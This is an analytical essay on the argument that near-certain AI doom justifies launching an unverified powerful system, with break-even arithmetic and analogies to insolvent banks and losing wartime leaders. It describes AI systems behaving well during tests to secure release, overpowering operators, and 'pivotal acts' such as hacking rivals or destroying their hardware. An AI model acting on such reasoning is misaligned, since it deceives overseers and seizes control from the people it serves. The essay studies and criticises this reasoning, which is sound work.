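# How pessimistic estimates of default AI risk lower the bar for risky deployment

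## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Many people who study advanced artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Some think this is almost certain unless someone intervenes. They may accept riskier deployments than more optimistic people would, such as switching on a powerful AI system that nobody can check beforehand, because even a small chance of success can look better than waiting.

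Much of the written debate about this reasoning dates from 2022 and took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about extinction from AI. The person mentioned most often is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. But the argument is not his program, and still less MIRI's. Since 2024, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), the institute has worked to convince policymakers and the public that a global halt is needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted by MIRI staff, that would stop dangerous advances toward superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until development can proceed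 safely. Criticism of the argument is therefore not necessarily criticism of Yudkowsky, and MIRI's current push for a halt does not refute the argument.

### Alignment and the limits of testing

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This is harder than it sounds because developers train modern systems rather than writing goals into them directly. They start with a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, give it examples or tasks, score its outputs, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers to raise the score. The resulting system scores well, but that does not establish what it will aim at in a situation unlike any in its training.

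Yudkowsky set out his reasons for expecting the worst in "AGI Ruin", a numbered list published in June 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's.) Some of his reasons concern the score used to train a system. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to please them perfectly also learns their mistakes. Even if the score were flawless, the system might not adopt it as its goal. He gives the example of evolution, in which natural selection favored our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. It is debatable whether training AI systems resembles natural selection in this respect, and Yudkowsky expected some readers to reject the comparison.

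Tests are a limited guide to how a system much more capable than people will behave in use, because the tests take place under safe conditions and the use does not. Developers can watch a weak system fail and correct it, but they need to know how a system behaves once it has the ability and the opportunity to overpower its operators. If a trial of that goes badly enough, nobody will be left to learn from the result. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. He thinks people would solve the problem of making such a system safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

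Good behavior during a test is also weak evidence that a system is aligned, because a system with aims of its own and enough understanding of its situation has a reason to behave well while its developers decide whether to release it. Developers could instead try to inspect the system's internals, but in 2022 Yudkowsky judged that nobody could interpret them well enough to tell whether a system was planning to kill people.

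The remaining option is to check the system's proposals, whatever its motives. This is difficult because people want such a system for plans they could not devise themselves. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the thirteenth century who receives the design of an air conditioner. This person could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered. He argues that if humans can foresee every consequence of an AI's plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain.

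All of this concerns a kind of system that does not yet exist, and many alignment researchers picture its arrival differently. One commenter on "AGI Ruin" expects dangerous systems to grow gradually out of weaker ones, with plenty of early evidence of misalignment and perhaps some smaller disasters before any system could destroy the world. If that happens, developers can learn a good deal about each system from its slightly weaker predecessor, and verification becomes a matter of degree. The argument for a desperate launch concerns the bad case, an *unverified system*, whose goals and behavior in untested situations its developers cannot reliably check before use.

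### Default risk

*Default risk* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody carries out the plan under discussion and events otherwise continue as expected. It differs from *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's overall probability of an AI catastrophe, because p(doom) already accounts for how much the person expects various plans to help.

An invented example shows how far p(doom) and default risk can differ. Suppose a researcher puts the probability that AI will kill most of humanity this century at 90 percent without a treaty against building superintelligence and 10 percent with one, and she thinks the treaty has even odds of happening. Her p(doom), for that outcome and period, is 50 percent. When she considers whether the treaty is worth having, the default is a world without it, so the default risk is 90 percent. When she considers whether to launch an unverified AI system, the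 default is a world without the launch, in which the treaty may still happen, so the default risk is 50 percent. The argument for a launch works only if the default risk in this second sense is close to 100 percent. A high p(doom), or a high risk without a treaty, does not by itself show that it is.

A similar caution applies to MIRI's own statement of the danger. MIRI (2026) holds that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Because this claim is conditional, a default risk also depends on how likely someone is to build such a system. If the probability that someone builds it is 60 percent, and the probability of catastrophe given that they do is 95 percent, then the risk from this source is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57 percent.

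Near-certainty of catastrophe therefore requires two kinds of pessimism. *Alignment pessimism* is the expectation of catastrophe because aligning powerful AI is technically very hard. *Coordination pessimism* is the expectation of catastrophe because developers and governments will not restrain themselves or one another. A person can hold one much more strongly than the other. For example, someone who despairs of alignment but has some hope for governments would naturally support a halt, and has much less reason to consider a desperate launch.

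### Pivotal acts

A coordination pessimist thinks one developer's caution does not help much. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the leader built nothing, or only something harmless, another developer would create the danger a little later.

This reasoning leads to the idea of a *pivotal act*, a single large action that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. People usually imagine an advanced AI performing it. Yudkowsky introduced the term for good events that settle the outcome or drastically improve the odds. Some writers have since broadened it to include anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* rejects that usage.

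Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run large AI systems. In the example, an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy every one of them. He does not propose that anyone do this. He wrote that every pivotal act he knew of was outside the range of what people can respectably discuss, so he chose an example that he could disown but that still conveyed how much power the job would take. He called it a mild overestimate of that power.

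In a gentler example, which accompanies the definition of the term, an AI builds a device for scanning human brains, and its makers then run copies of fifty researchers at ten thousand times normal speed. This would give them 500,000 person-years of alignment work in one calendar year. It would not in itself save the world, since the researchers might still fail, but it would remove the pressure of competing against projects whose researchers think at ordinary speed. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, listed harsher examples of how a project might forcibly shut down its rivals: hacking into their computers and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running media campaigns to have them closed by legal means, or demonstrating such powers and making threats.

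Yudkowsky argues that no AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out a pivotal act. Some of the people who oppose shutting down AI development are about as capable as those who want to. If those who want a shutdown could impose one with the means they already have, they would not need to wait for an AI to do it. He gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop anyone else from developing AI. If he is right, any AI powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act would also be lethal if its goals were wrong, and nobody could test the act first on a harmless AI.

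Not everyone thinks the job takes so much power. One commenter on Critch's post pointed out that an AI might disable competing projects by spending a month finding a few bugs in widely used software and writing something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. That would require the abilities of a skilled hacker, which fall far short of the power to remake the physical world. It is less clear that such an attack would stop competitors for long, and a shutdown of a few months does not remove the danger.

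### The argument step by step

With these ideas in place, the argument takes five premises.

1. Unless someone intervenes, a catastrophe from AI is nearly certain.
2. Ordinary politics and ordinary research will not change that in time.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI system could change it, by performing a pivotal act.
4. The system that the developers have, though unverified, has some chance of doing what they intend.
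5. If it fails, the result is no worse than what was coming anyway.

Therefore the developers should deploy it. From here on, *the gamble* means this deployment of a powerful, unverified system in the hope of preventing a catastrophe that its developers otherwise expect.

Critch's post describes a shorter, related argument that he had heard from dozens of people. Its first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with extreme care. Its second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI leaves other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. Critch agreed with both premises, apart from a quibble over wording, but rejected the conclusion. He reported that at least a dozen of the people he had met meant it seriously, and that successful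 companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to share the view.

The group in Critch's version already believes that it can safely give its AGI instructions. The gamble replaces that belief with "some chance", a much weaker condition that pessimism about the default makes look reasonable. A developer who has no safe system and finds the alternatives tolerable will not launch. A system that will probably go wrong begins to look attractive only if the developer expects catastrophe anyway and thinks failure would make things no worse.

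Most of the dispute was over the premise that politics and research will not help in time. Critch held that the people he had heard were committing a fallacy by assuming that an AI company must do everything itself, when it could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate. A commenter replied that these people "aren't engaging in a fallacy, they're just much more pessimistic" about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions. The commenter added that it is no use telling someone the matter is a job for the United Nations if that person has no way to make the United Nations care, but agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful. Another participant thought that most proponents of a pivotal act would themselves give it a low probability of success, but would give regulation a lower one.

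The commenter seems to be right on the logic, since a person who has considered regulation and judged it hopeless has not overlooked it. But this makes the premise a forecast about governments and companies, and forecasts can go out of date. One argument for pessimism in the LessWrong thread under *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* was that governments had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new and sometimes more dangerous properties. By the autumn of 2026, however, MIRI could point to calls by the heads of AI companies, and by more than a thousand employees, for a possible slowdown across the industry. These calls fall far short of a halt, but they give anyone who adopted the premise in 2022 reason to reconsider it.

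The premise that a powerful AI could change the outcome also hides a choice about how much the AI has to do. One participant in the discussion under Critch's post argued that a person who could build an aligned AI of unlimited power in a basement would need no political skill, while a ruler with unlimited political power would need no AI. Realistic strategies lie between these extremes, and the less a plan requires of the AI, the safer the AI can be, because weaker and narrower systems are easier to align and test. Critch's follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argued that humanity could reach an equally decisive result by acceptable means and without a single dramatic act. One reader doubted that anyone could currently name such a strategy. If one exists, people do not have to choose between a doomed world and an all-powerful, unverified AI.

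The premise that failure is no worse than the default is safest when both mean that everyone dies. But people often use "catastrophe" more loosely. If the default risk includes outcomes in which a billion people die, or in which humans survive but lose control of their future, then a failed launch that kills everyone is worse than much of what it was meant to prevent. Extinction may not be the worst outcome, either. One contributor to the later debate about pivotal acts worried chiefly about an AI that reliably pursues a badly chosen goal, and thought this could turn out far worse. The first premise also includes the word "nearly", which leaves some chance that things would turn out well without the launch. A failed launch gives up that chance, so "some chance" of success is not yet enough to justify the conclusion.

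### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Alexander wrote

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky writes that if someone can get a powerful AGI to carry out a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, he will take it. At first sight, this seems to endorse the gamble. It accepts far more risk than people would tolerate from any other technology. A system with a one-in-three chance of killing two billion people would meet the condition, even though the expected death toll would be more than 650 million.

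The sentence has a narrower meaning in context, because it comes from a passage in which Yudkowsky explains what he is asking for when he talks about alignment. His standard is very low, and he would say the developers have solved alignment if there are any survivors. He is answering readers who suppose that he wants a mathematical proof of safety, or an AI that shares human values in every detail, and who think the problem is hard only because he has set the standard so high. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting from a near-certainty of killing everyone to anything less, and that a project that managed this could probably bring the risk below five percent with only slightly more effort.

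He also says that current techniques are not on course to meet even this low standard, and that every plan he knows of has gaping holes. He is therefore stating how much risk he would tolerate from a system that, in his view, no available method can produce, and is not recommending that anyone deploy one now.

Yudkowsky also wants "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI will not kill literally everyone. In the gamble, the developers cannot verify their system, so it is hard to see how they could justify such an estimate. A guess of forty percent from people who badly need the figure to be under fifty would hardly count. But Yudkowsky names a level of risk he would accept without saying it is the highest he would accept, and elsewhere in the passage he describes the basic challenge as obtaining any significant chance of survivors. So we cannot infer from the sentence that he would have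 turned down a system with a sixty percent chance of killing a billion people. The sentence also leaves open who would launch the system and with whose permission.

Even with these qualifications, the sentence shows how a pessimistic estimate of default risk lowers the bar for deployment. Nobody who put that risk at five percent would have written it. Yudkowsky compares a terrible machine with an alternative he considers worse, so he holds the machine to a lower standard. A reader who adopts that standard and is more hopeful about a particular system has most of the argument for taking the gamble.

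Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote in October 2022 that some people will probably need to do a pivotal act. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. Since there was none, he thought the task fell to whoever happened to be in a position to prevent the disaster, though he saw an enormous moral hazard in this. Soares thought by far the most likely outcome was that developers would get alignment wrong and destroy everyone, but the people he pictured performing the act had first solved alignment well enough to survive it. His view of what survival would require therefore does not support the gamble either, because it does not imply that an attempt with an unaligned system would improve anyone's prospects.

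The blogger Scott Alexander considered a decision closer to the one a developer would actually face. Commenting on Critch's post, he agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act is not necessarily a good idea. But he also considered a team that finds it already has an AI capable of destroying all competing projects. He argued that this discovery is evidence that others are close behind and that existing regulation has failed, since it did not stop this team, so perhaps a well-meaning team in this unusual position should act. He accepted that rushing ahead without being sure of the AI's alignment would be very dangerous, but he thought the team could use ordinary cost-benefit reasoning to weigh the risk that its own AI is unaligned if it acts now against the risk that somebody else creates an unaligned one while it waits. He then asked whether there was any reason to think that teams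 would be systematically biased when they made this calculation.

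## The arithmetic of a long shot against near-certain catastrophe

The cost-benefit calculation that Alexander had in mind fits on one line if the developers can only deploy their system now or never. (Many real teams could also deploy later, which changes the calculation.) Let *d* be the default risk, and let *s* be the chance that the launch succeeds, meaning that the system does what its developers intend and the danger ends. Suppose also that surviving because of the launch is as good as surviving without it, and that all catastrophes are equally bad.

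If the developers hold back, the world survives with probability 1 − *d*. If they deploy, it survives with probability *s*. Deploying is therefore the better choice when

*s* > 1 − *d*

The quantity on the right is the *break-even chance*, the lowest probability of success at which the gamble is as good as waiting. The developers may therefore run any risk of failure smaller than the default risk. On these assumptions, someone who puts the default risk at 99 percent should launch a system that has a 98 percent chance of killing everyone.

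The table gives the break-even chance for five levels of default risk and applies each to a hypothetical launch with a 5 percent chance of success.

| Default risk | Break-even chance | Change in the chance of survival if the 5 percent plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | up 4 percentage points |
| 95% | 5% | none |
| 90% | 10% | down 5 points |
| 50% | 50% | down 45 points |
| 10% | 90% | down 85 points |

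### One launch, five observers

Each row of the table can be read as a different observer's estimate of the default risk. The observer at 99 percent expects the launch to multiply the world's chance of survival by five. The observer at 90 percent is also a pessimist by most people's standards, but expects the launch to halve that chance. The observer at 10 percent thinks the world would probably be fine without the launch and probably wouldn't survive it. In a world of eight billion people, the first observer expects the launch to save 320 million lives on average, and the last expects it to cause 6.8 billion additional deaths.

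All five observers think the launch has a 95 percent chance of failing, but they disagree about what will happen without it. More tests of the system will therefore not get them to agree on whether to launch, unless the results greatly raise their estimate of its chance of success. The observer who puts the risk of catastrophe without the launch at 10 percent would need that estimate to rise from 5 percent to 90 percent.

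Published estimates of AI risk cover most of this range. Yudkowsky's estimate in *AGI Ruin*, near-certain catastrophe, is at the top. Scher and colleagues quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes very wrong on the scale of human civilization. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave about a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction.

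These figures describe different outcomes, the quoted statements give no time frame, and none of the figures is a default risk for a particular launch. Treated as rough stand-ins, they would put the break-even chance at 80 percent for Bengio, between 75 and 90 percent for Amodei, 98 percent for Aaronson and close to zero for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said he would take odds slightly better than even. On that basis, those odds seem cautious, because a launch with even odds already breaks even at a default risk of 50 percent.

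Aaronson's post also shows that the figure depends on which catastrophes a person counts. He put the probability of some existential catastrophe in the coming century much higher than 2 percent, citing nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. Whether those belong in *d* depends on the plan. A launch that destroyed the world's GPUs would do nothing about nuclear war, so anyone who counted nuclear war in *d* would also have to subtract it from the plan's chance of success.

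The observer at 99 percent reasons validly from the two probabilities and the assumption about values. Calling the conclusion reckless does not refute it, so a critic has to dispute one of those inputs.

### Small differences near certainty

The default risk is the easiest input to dispute because the break-even chance is so sensitive to it near the top of the scale. Lowering the estimate from 99 percent to 95 multiplies the break-even chance by five, from 1 percent to 5, and eliminates the whole gain from the 5 percent plan. The same four-point drop from 54 percent to 50 raises the break-even chance only from 46 percent to 50. Someone who raises their estimate from 99 percent to 99.9 should accept a launch with a one-in-200 chance of success.

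The best evidence on whether people can tell 95 percent from 99 comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in a tournament on world politics, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. To see whether fine distinctions carried information, they sorted the forecasts into seven equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much less accurate the forecasts became.

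Rounding made forecasts less accurate over most of the scale, which was Friedman and colleagues' main finding and a point in favor of precise numbers, but the results differed at the extremes. The top bin ran from 86 to 100 percent, so every forecast in it became roughly 93. For forecasters as a whole, this made the error score 3.4 percent worse on average but very slightly better on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding the extreme forecasts improved both the average and the median. For the gamble, the forecasts in that top bin correspond to break-even chances from 14 percent down to zero.

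The exceptions were the superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year. Rounding their most extreme forecasts made their error scores 32 percent worse at the median, so they could evidently tell very likely from almost certain. But their questions closed, on average, 76 days after the forecast, and they had a record of results to learn from. Friedman and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data how well precision holds up over several years. Nobody has had the chance to practice forecasting the end of the world, so it is doubtful that anyone has this skill for it.

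The other side of the comparison poses a further difficulty, because *s* is a tiny probability too. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, from the organizers of a forecasting tournament on existential risk, describes a known instability in such estimates. People usually treat a very small chance as zero, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much bigger than it is. A team that has spent months thinking about how its plan might work may have given little thought to how the world might survive without it. The team could then overestimate the plan's chance of working and treat the chance of surviving without it as zero.

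Errors of this kind also do not cancel out. Since the plan succeeds one time in twenty, launching it can raise the chance of survival by at most 5 percentage points, even if the default is certain doom, but can lower it by nearly 95 if the default turns out to be mild. A small doubt about a high risk estimate can therefore reverse the decision. Suppose a researcher's best analysis gives a default risk of 99 percent, but she thinks there is one chance in ten that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 50. Her overall default risk is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 50, or about 94 percent. The plan would now need about a 6 percent chance of success to break even, so she should turn it down.

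### When outcomes differ in value

The rule so far treats a catastrophe this afternoon and a catastrophe in twenty years as equally bad. Most people would not, and dropping the assumption takes four values instead of two. Let *A* be the value of a successful launch, *F* the value of a failed one, *W* the value of surviving by waiting, and *C* the value of a catastrophe that comes later because nobody launched. Deploying is better when

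*sA* + (1 − *s*)*F* > (1 − *d*)*W* + *dC*

and, as long as success is better than failure, the break-even chance is

[(1 − *d*)*W* + *dC* − *F*] / (*A* − *F*)

With *A* and *W* at 1 and *F* and *C* at 0, this reduces to 1 − *d*, as before. Now suppose a later catastrophe is slightly better than an immediate one, because people get to live in the meantime, and set *C* at 0.02. At a default risk of 99 percent, the break-even chance rises from 1 percent to about 3 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298), and the 5 percent plan loses about half its advantage. At a default risk of 50 percent, the break-even chance rises only from 50 percent to 51. The time before a catastrophe matters most to the people who are surest it is coming, because they expect to get little else by waiting.

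Whether 0.02 is a reasonable figure depends on what survival would be worth. Riley Harris's *Summary* reports an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when that risk is lower. This is partly because escaping one danger adds little to humanity's expected future if others just as bad follow. Suppose that after AI has ceased to be a threat, a 20 percent chance of extinction remains in every century. Humanity can then expect to last about five more centuries, and delaying a catastrophe by ten years saves 2 percent of that, which could be the source of a figure like 0.02. If the later risk is only 0.1 percent per century, the expected future is a thousand centuries long, ten years are a negligible part of it, and the break-even chance falls back to 1 percent. Pessimism about later risks therefore raises the bar for a launch, unlike pessimism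 about AI, which lowers it.

The ten years matter much more to someone who cares only about people now alive. If those people have 40 years left on average, a failed launch that kills them today would take all 40, while a default catastrophe in ten years would still leave them a quarter of that time. At a default risk of 99 percent, the launch would then need about a 26 percent chance of success to break even, and the 5 percent plan falls far short.

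That result assumes that a successful launch gives people only the lives they would have had anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) assumes that it gives them far more. It also starts with a choice between launching now and never launching, and compares the life expectancy of existing people under each. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if *s* × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even chance of success is just under 3 percent, and the acceptable risk of annihilation is up to about 97 percent.

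This is as low a bar as an extreme pessimist would set, yet Bostrom does not assume that AI will destroy the world by default. The default in his model is ordinary death from old age and disease, and he compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. A very high value for success lowers the bar in his model, as near-certain doom does in the gamble. With a life expectancy of 60 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400, the break-even chance of success rises to 40/60, or 67 percent.

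Someone who believes both that catastrophe is nearly certain by default and that a successful launch would greatly extend life can justify launching with very little chance of success. In the earlier case, where the default catastrophe comes in ten years with 99 percent probability, the break-even chance of success is 26 percent if a successful launch leads to an ordinary lifespan. If it leads to 1,400 years of life instead, the break-even chance falls to 0.7 percent.

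Bostrom then adds timing, discounting and quality of life to this first model. Haggstrom notes in *Full speed ahead* that an immediate launch is best in some of the paper's cases even at a 95 percent risk of doom, but he was struck most by the paper's single-minded focus on people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations would give much more weight to extinction, because it would prevent those generations from existing. Because the test is based on years of life, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years would also pass (0.03 × 1,400 is 42), though few people would call that an improvement.

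*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) starts from a similar point but reaches nearly the opposite answer. It calculates how much risk of immediate extinction a planner weighing the welfare of a whole society would accept in return for economic growth of 30 percent a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent and fairly strong risk aversion, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.0028 percent. The break-even chance of survival is therefore above 99.99 percent, compared with below 3 percent for Bostrom.

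The gap comes from how much success is worth. In the economists' example, each increase in wealth adds less to welfare than the one before, and welfare has an upper limit. The threshold of 0.0028 percent implies that a successful AI makes the future only about 0.003 percent better than a future without it, which is too small a gain to justify risking extinction. With weaker risk aversion, welfare has no upper limit, and the planner tolerates much more risk.

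But even this cautious planner assumes a safe alternative. If the world without the AI had a 99 percent chance of being destroyed just as soon, the break-even chance of success would fall from over 99.99 percent to about 1 percent, with no change in the planner's attitude to risk. The argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise. An extremely careful person can still accept a reckless launch if they estimate that the default risk is high enough and the catastrophe close enough.

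The calculation so far assumes that success is final. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* examines an economic model in which fast enough population growth after AI would lead a society to accept a near-zero chance of survival, and notes that such a rule might be fine for a single decision but ensures ruin if society has to keep applying it. The gamble has the same problem. If a successful launch held back rival projects for only a few years, and the developers then had to gamble again at the same odds, their overall chance of success would fall from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. That is worse than the 1 percent chance they would have by waiting, even at a default risk of 99 percent. The temporary shutdowns that some people call pivotal acts are therefore worth much less than the formula assumes, unless something else makes the world safe before they end.

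A failed launch might also be worse than extinction, for example if the AI kept people alive in terrible conditions. This would make *F* negative. Suppose that one failure in twenty produces a world as bad as survival is good, and that the rest kill everyone. The average value of a failure is then −0.05. If the default catastrophe is always extinction, worth 0, the break-even chance at a default risk of 99 percent rises from 1 percent to 5.7 percent, which rules out the 5 percent plan. If the default catastrophe carries the same one-in-twenty chance of something worse, the break-even chance goes back to 1 percent. An opponent of the launch who argues that misaligned AI might bring about a fate worse than death would therefore have to show that this is more likely with the developers' AI than with their rivals'.

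## Why losing generals and failing banks take bad gambles

The argument's fifth premise, that a failed launch is no worse than what was coming anyway, limits how much the developers can lose by launching. Owners of failing banks and leaders of losing countries sometimes have limited losses too, which can make a bet attractive to them even though it is terrible for everyone else. Economists and political scientists use the term *gambling for resurrection* for taking a bad bet because one is already losing and bears little or none of any further loss.

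### The owners of an insolvent bank

Suppose a bank has assets worth 90 and owes 100 in government-insured deposits. If the owners take no risks, they get nothing and the insurer covers the 10 that depositors are still owed. The owners don't have to cover it because the law limits their losses to what they have invested.

The owners could instead put everything into a venture that pays 150 with a probability of 10 percent and 40 otherwise.

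| | Value of the assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Gamble succeeds (10%) | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Gamble fails (90%) | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Gamble on average | 51 | 5 | 54 |

The venture is a terrible investment, since it turns 90 into an average of 51. But it gives the owners an expected 5 instead of nothing. The insurer's expected loss rises by 44, which is the venture's expected loss of 39 plus the owners' gain of 5.

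Without the floor, the owners would have to make up any shortfall themselves, and they would refuse the gamble because it would cost them an average of 49, compared with 10 for the safe course. They would also refuse if the bank were healthy. With assets of 120, their stake would be worth 20, more than the 5 they could expect from the gamble. In this example, they gamble only when their stake is worth less than 5. Once it is worth nothing, they prefer any gamble that could leave the bank with assets above 100, however small the chance and however large the loss if it fails.

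Many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were in this position in the 1980s. Thrifts took in savings and lent the money out for years at a time, mostly as mortgages. When interest rates rose, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, a federal agency, insured the deposits but lacked the resources to deal with all the insolvent thrifts, and regulators let many of them stay open. The economist Edward Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, wrote that this leniency had divided the industry into the living and the living dead. He blamed the agency and Congress, which were supposed to act for the taxpayer, for using their discretion shortsightedly.

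The thrifts that regulators closed between 1980 and 1988 had been insolvent for about 18 months on average, so their owners had plenty of time to gamble with insured money. The regulators were also gambling, because they delayed closure in the hope that growth and luck would make the thrifts solvent again.

The cleanup eventually cost about $200 billion in 1990 dollars, but this total is weak evidence of gambling. The insurer's shortfall may have reached $100 billion as early as 1982, when high interest rates were the main problem, and a collapse in property prices and fraud added to the losses later. The owners had the motive and opportunity to gamble, but we can't tell from the total how much of the loss came from deliberate long shots.

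### What troubled banks do

A more direct test is to watch what banks do when they get into trouble. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) does this with the quarterly reports that all US commercial banks must file, covering 15,915 banks from 1985 to 1994 and 8,131 from 2005 to 2014. It counts a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth on two measures: its equity (what the owners would have left after paying its debts) as a share of its assets, and its equity compared with the usual swings in its earnings. Distressed banks had roughly a 20 percent chance of failing within three years, compared with about 2 percent for banks in general.

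On average these banks took less risk, so the theory that distress leads to gambling does not describe their typical behavior. In the year after a quarter of distress, they raised their equity by about 0.8 percent of assets in the earlier period and 0.55 percent in the later one. They cut dividends, closed branches, reduced their lending and lowered the interest they offered to depositors, although a gambling bank would be expected to raise that interest to attract money. Their earnings also became less volatile. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, banks still became more cautious, but the response was only about half as strong.

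Ben-David and colleagues suggest several forces that could outweigh the temptation to gamble. Managers care about their reputations, depositors and lenders may pull out their money, regulators may step in, and a bank that survives can expect future profits. But Ben-David and colleagues also cite studies that did find gambling. In one, banks whose share prices had slumped tended to shift into riskier assets. In another, Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners after the turmoil of August 2007.

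Most distressed banks in this study were not yet in the position of the bank with assets of 90. In the earlier period, a bank could count as distressed with equity of up to 6 percent of its assets. At that level, the owners of a bank with debts of 100 would still have a stake of about 6.5 and would turn down the gamble in the table. The study therefore shows that banks generally become more careful as they approach the floor, but it is less informative about banks already at it. It also reports averages, which could hide a reckless minority. A 2020 version, *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, limits its conclusion to what distressed banks do on average.

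### Leaders who are losing a war

The worst outcome a political leader faces is usually losing office. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) built a mathematical model of how voters impose this penalty. Citizens know much less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they judge the leader by its outcome. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who would be removed for stopping might still win by continuing. The leader may therefore continue a war that citizens would end if they knew what the leader knows.

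When leaders who lose a war face worse than retirement, their punishment often depends less on how badly they lose. In *Fighting for Survival*, the political scientist Hein Goemans (2000) compared what happened to losing leaders in democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no share in it. He recorded whether these leaders stayed in power, lost it, or lost it and were also exiled, imprisoned or killed. Only leaders of mixed regimes were likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lost moderately or disastrously, so they gained nothing personally by accepting a moderate defeat. Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when the loser was a mixed regime.

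His book *War and Punishment* (2000) explains why the other two kinds of regime should be more willing to quit a losing war. A democratic government wants to appease its voters, and a dictator wants to keep enemies at home from overthrowing him. A dictator who gets out of a losing war early may well keep power, so he still has something to lose from a further defeat.

Later evidence supports only part of this. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, tested the claim on 77 observations of wars between states, allowing for terrain, military strategy, the balance of power and other influences on war length. If Goemans were right, wars should have lasted longest when the loser was partly democratic. Weisiger found that these losers behaved almost exactly like full dictatorships. More democratic losers did fight shorter and less deadly wars, which fits the idea that leaders who answer to the public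 find it harder to continue a losing war, but does not support a special floor for partly democratic regimes.

### Germany's submarine gamble

In January 1917, Germany decided to have its submarines sink merchant ships on sight, including those of neutral countries. Its leaders hoped to cut off Britain's supplies and force it to negotiate, though they also expected the decision to bring the United States into the war against them. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) reconstructed the decision from official documents, memoirs and the work of historians.

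By late 1916, German leaders thought they were losing. General Erich Ludendorff, who effectively ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. An Austro-Hungarian diplomat summarized the German case for the submarines: time favored the enemy, and Germany and its allies had no prospect of success if they fought on after 1917.

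A compromise peace might have been tolerable for most Germans, but it looked fatal to the people in charge. The landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the state had refused to share power with the growing working class. They planned to reward the public for its sacrifices with conquered land and payments from defeated enemies. Without these gains, they expected higher taxes, unrest and perhaps revolution. British leaders were willing to reward their people by extending the vote, and did so in 1918. They were also confident of winning, so they offered terms they knew Germany would reject.

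Goemans and Fey model this with leaders who care only about staying in office. Suppose a leader needs a result of at least 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 to survive politically, and the war is heading for 30. A gamble with equal chances of 60 and 0 also averages 30, so the country gains nothing on average, but the leader's chance of keeping office rises from almost nothing to one half. A leader heading for 70 would have no reason to take a similar risk. For leaders to gamble this way, it is enough that citizens cannot credibly promise to spare a leader who brings home a poor result. The public does not have to be ignorant, as it does in Downs and Rocke's account.

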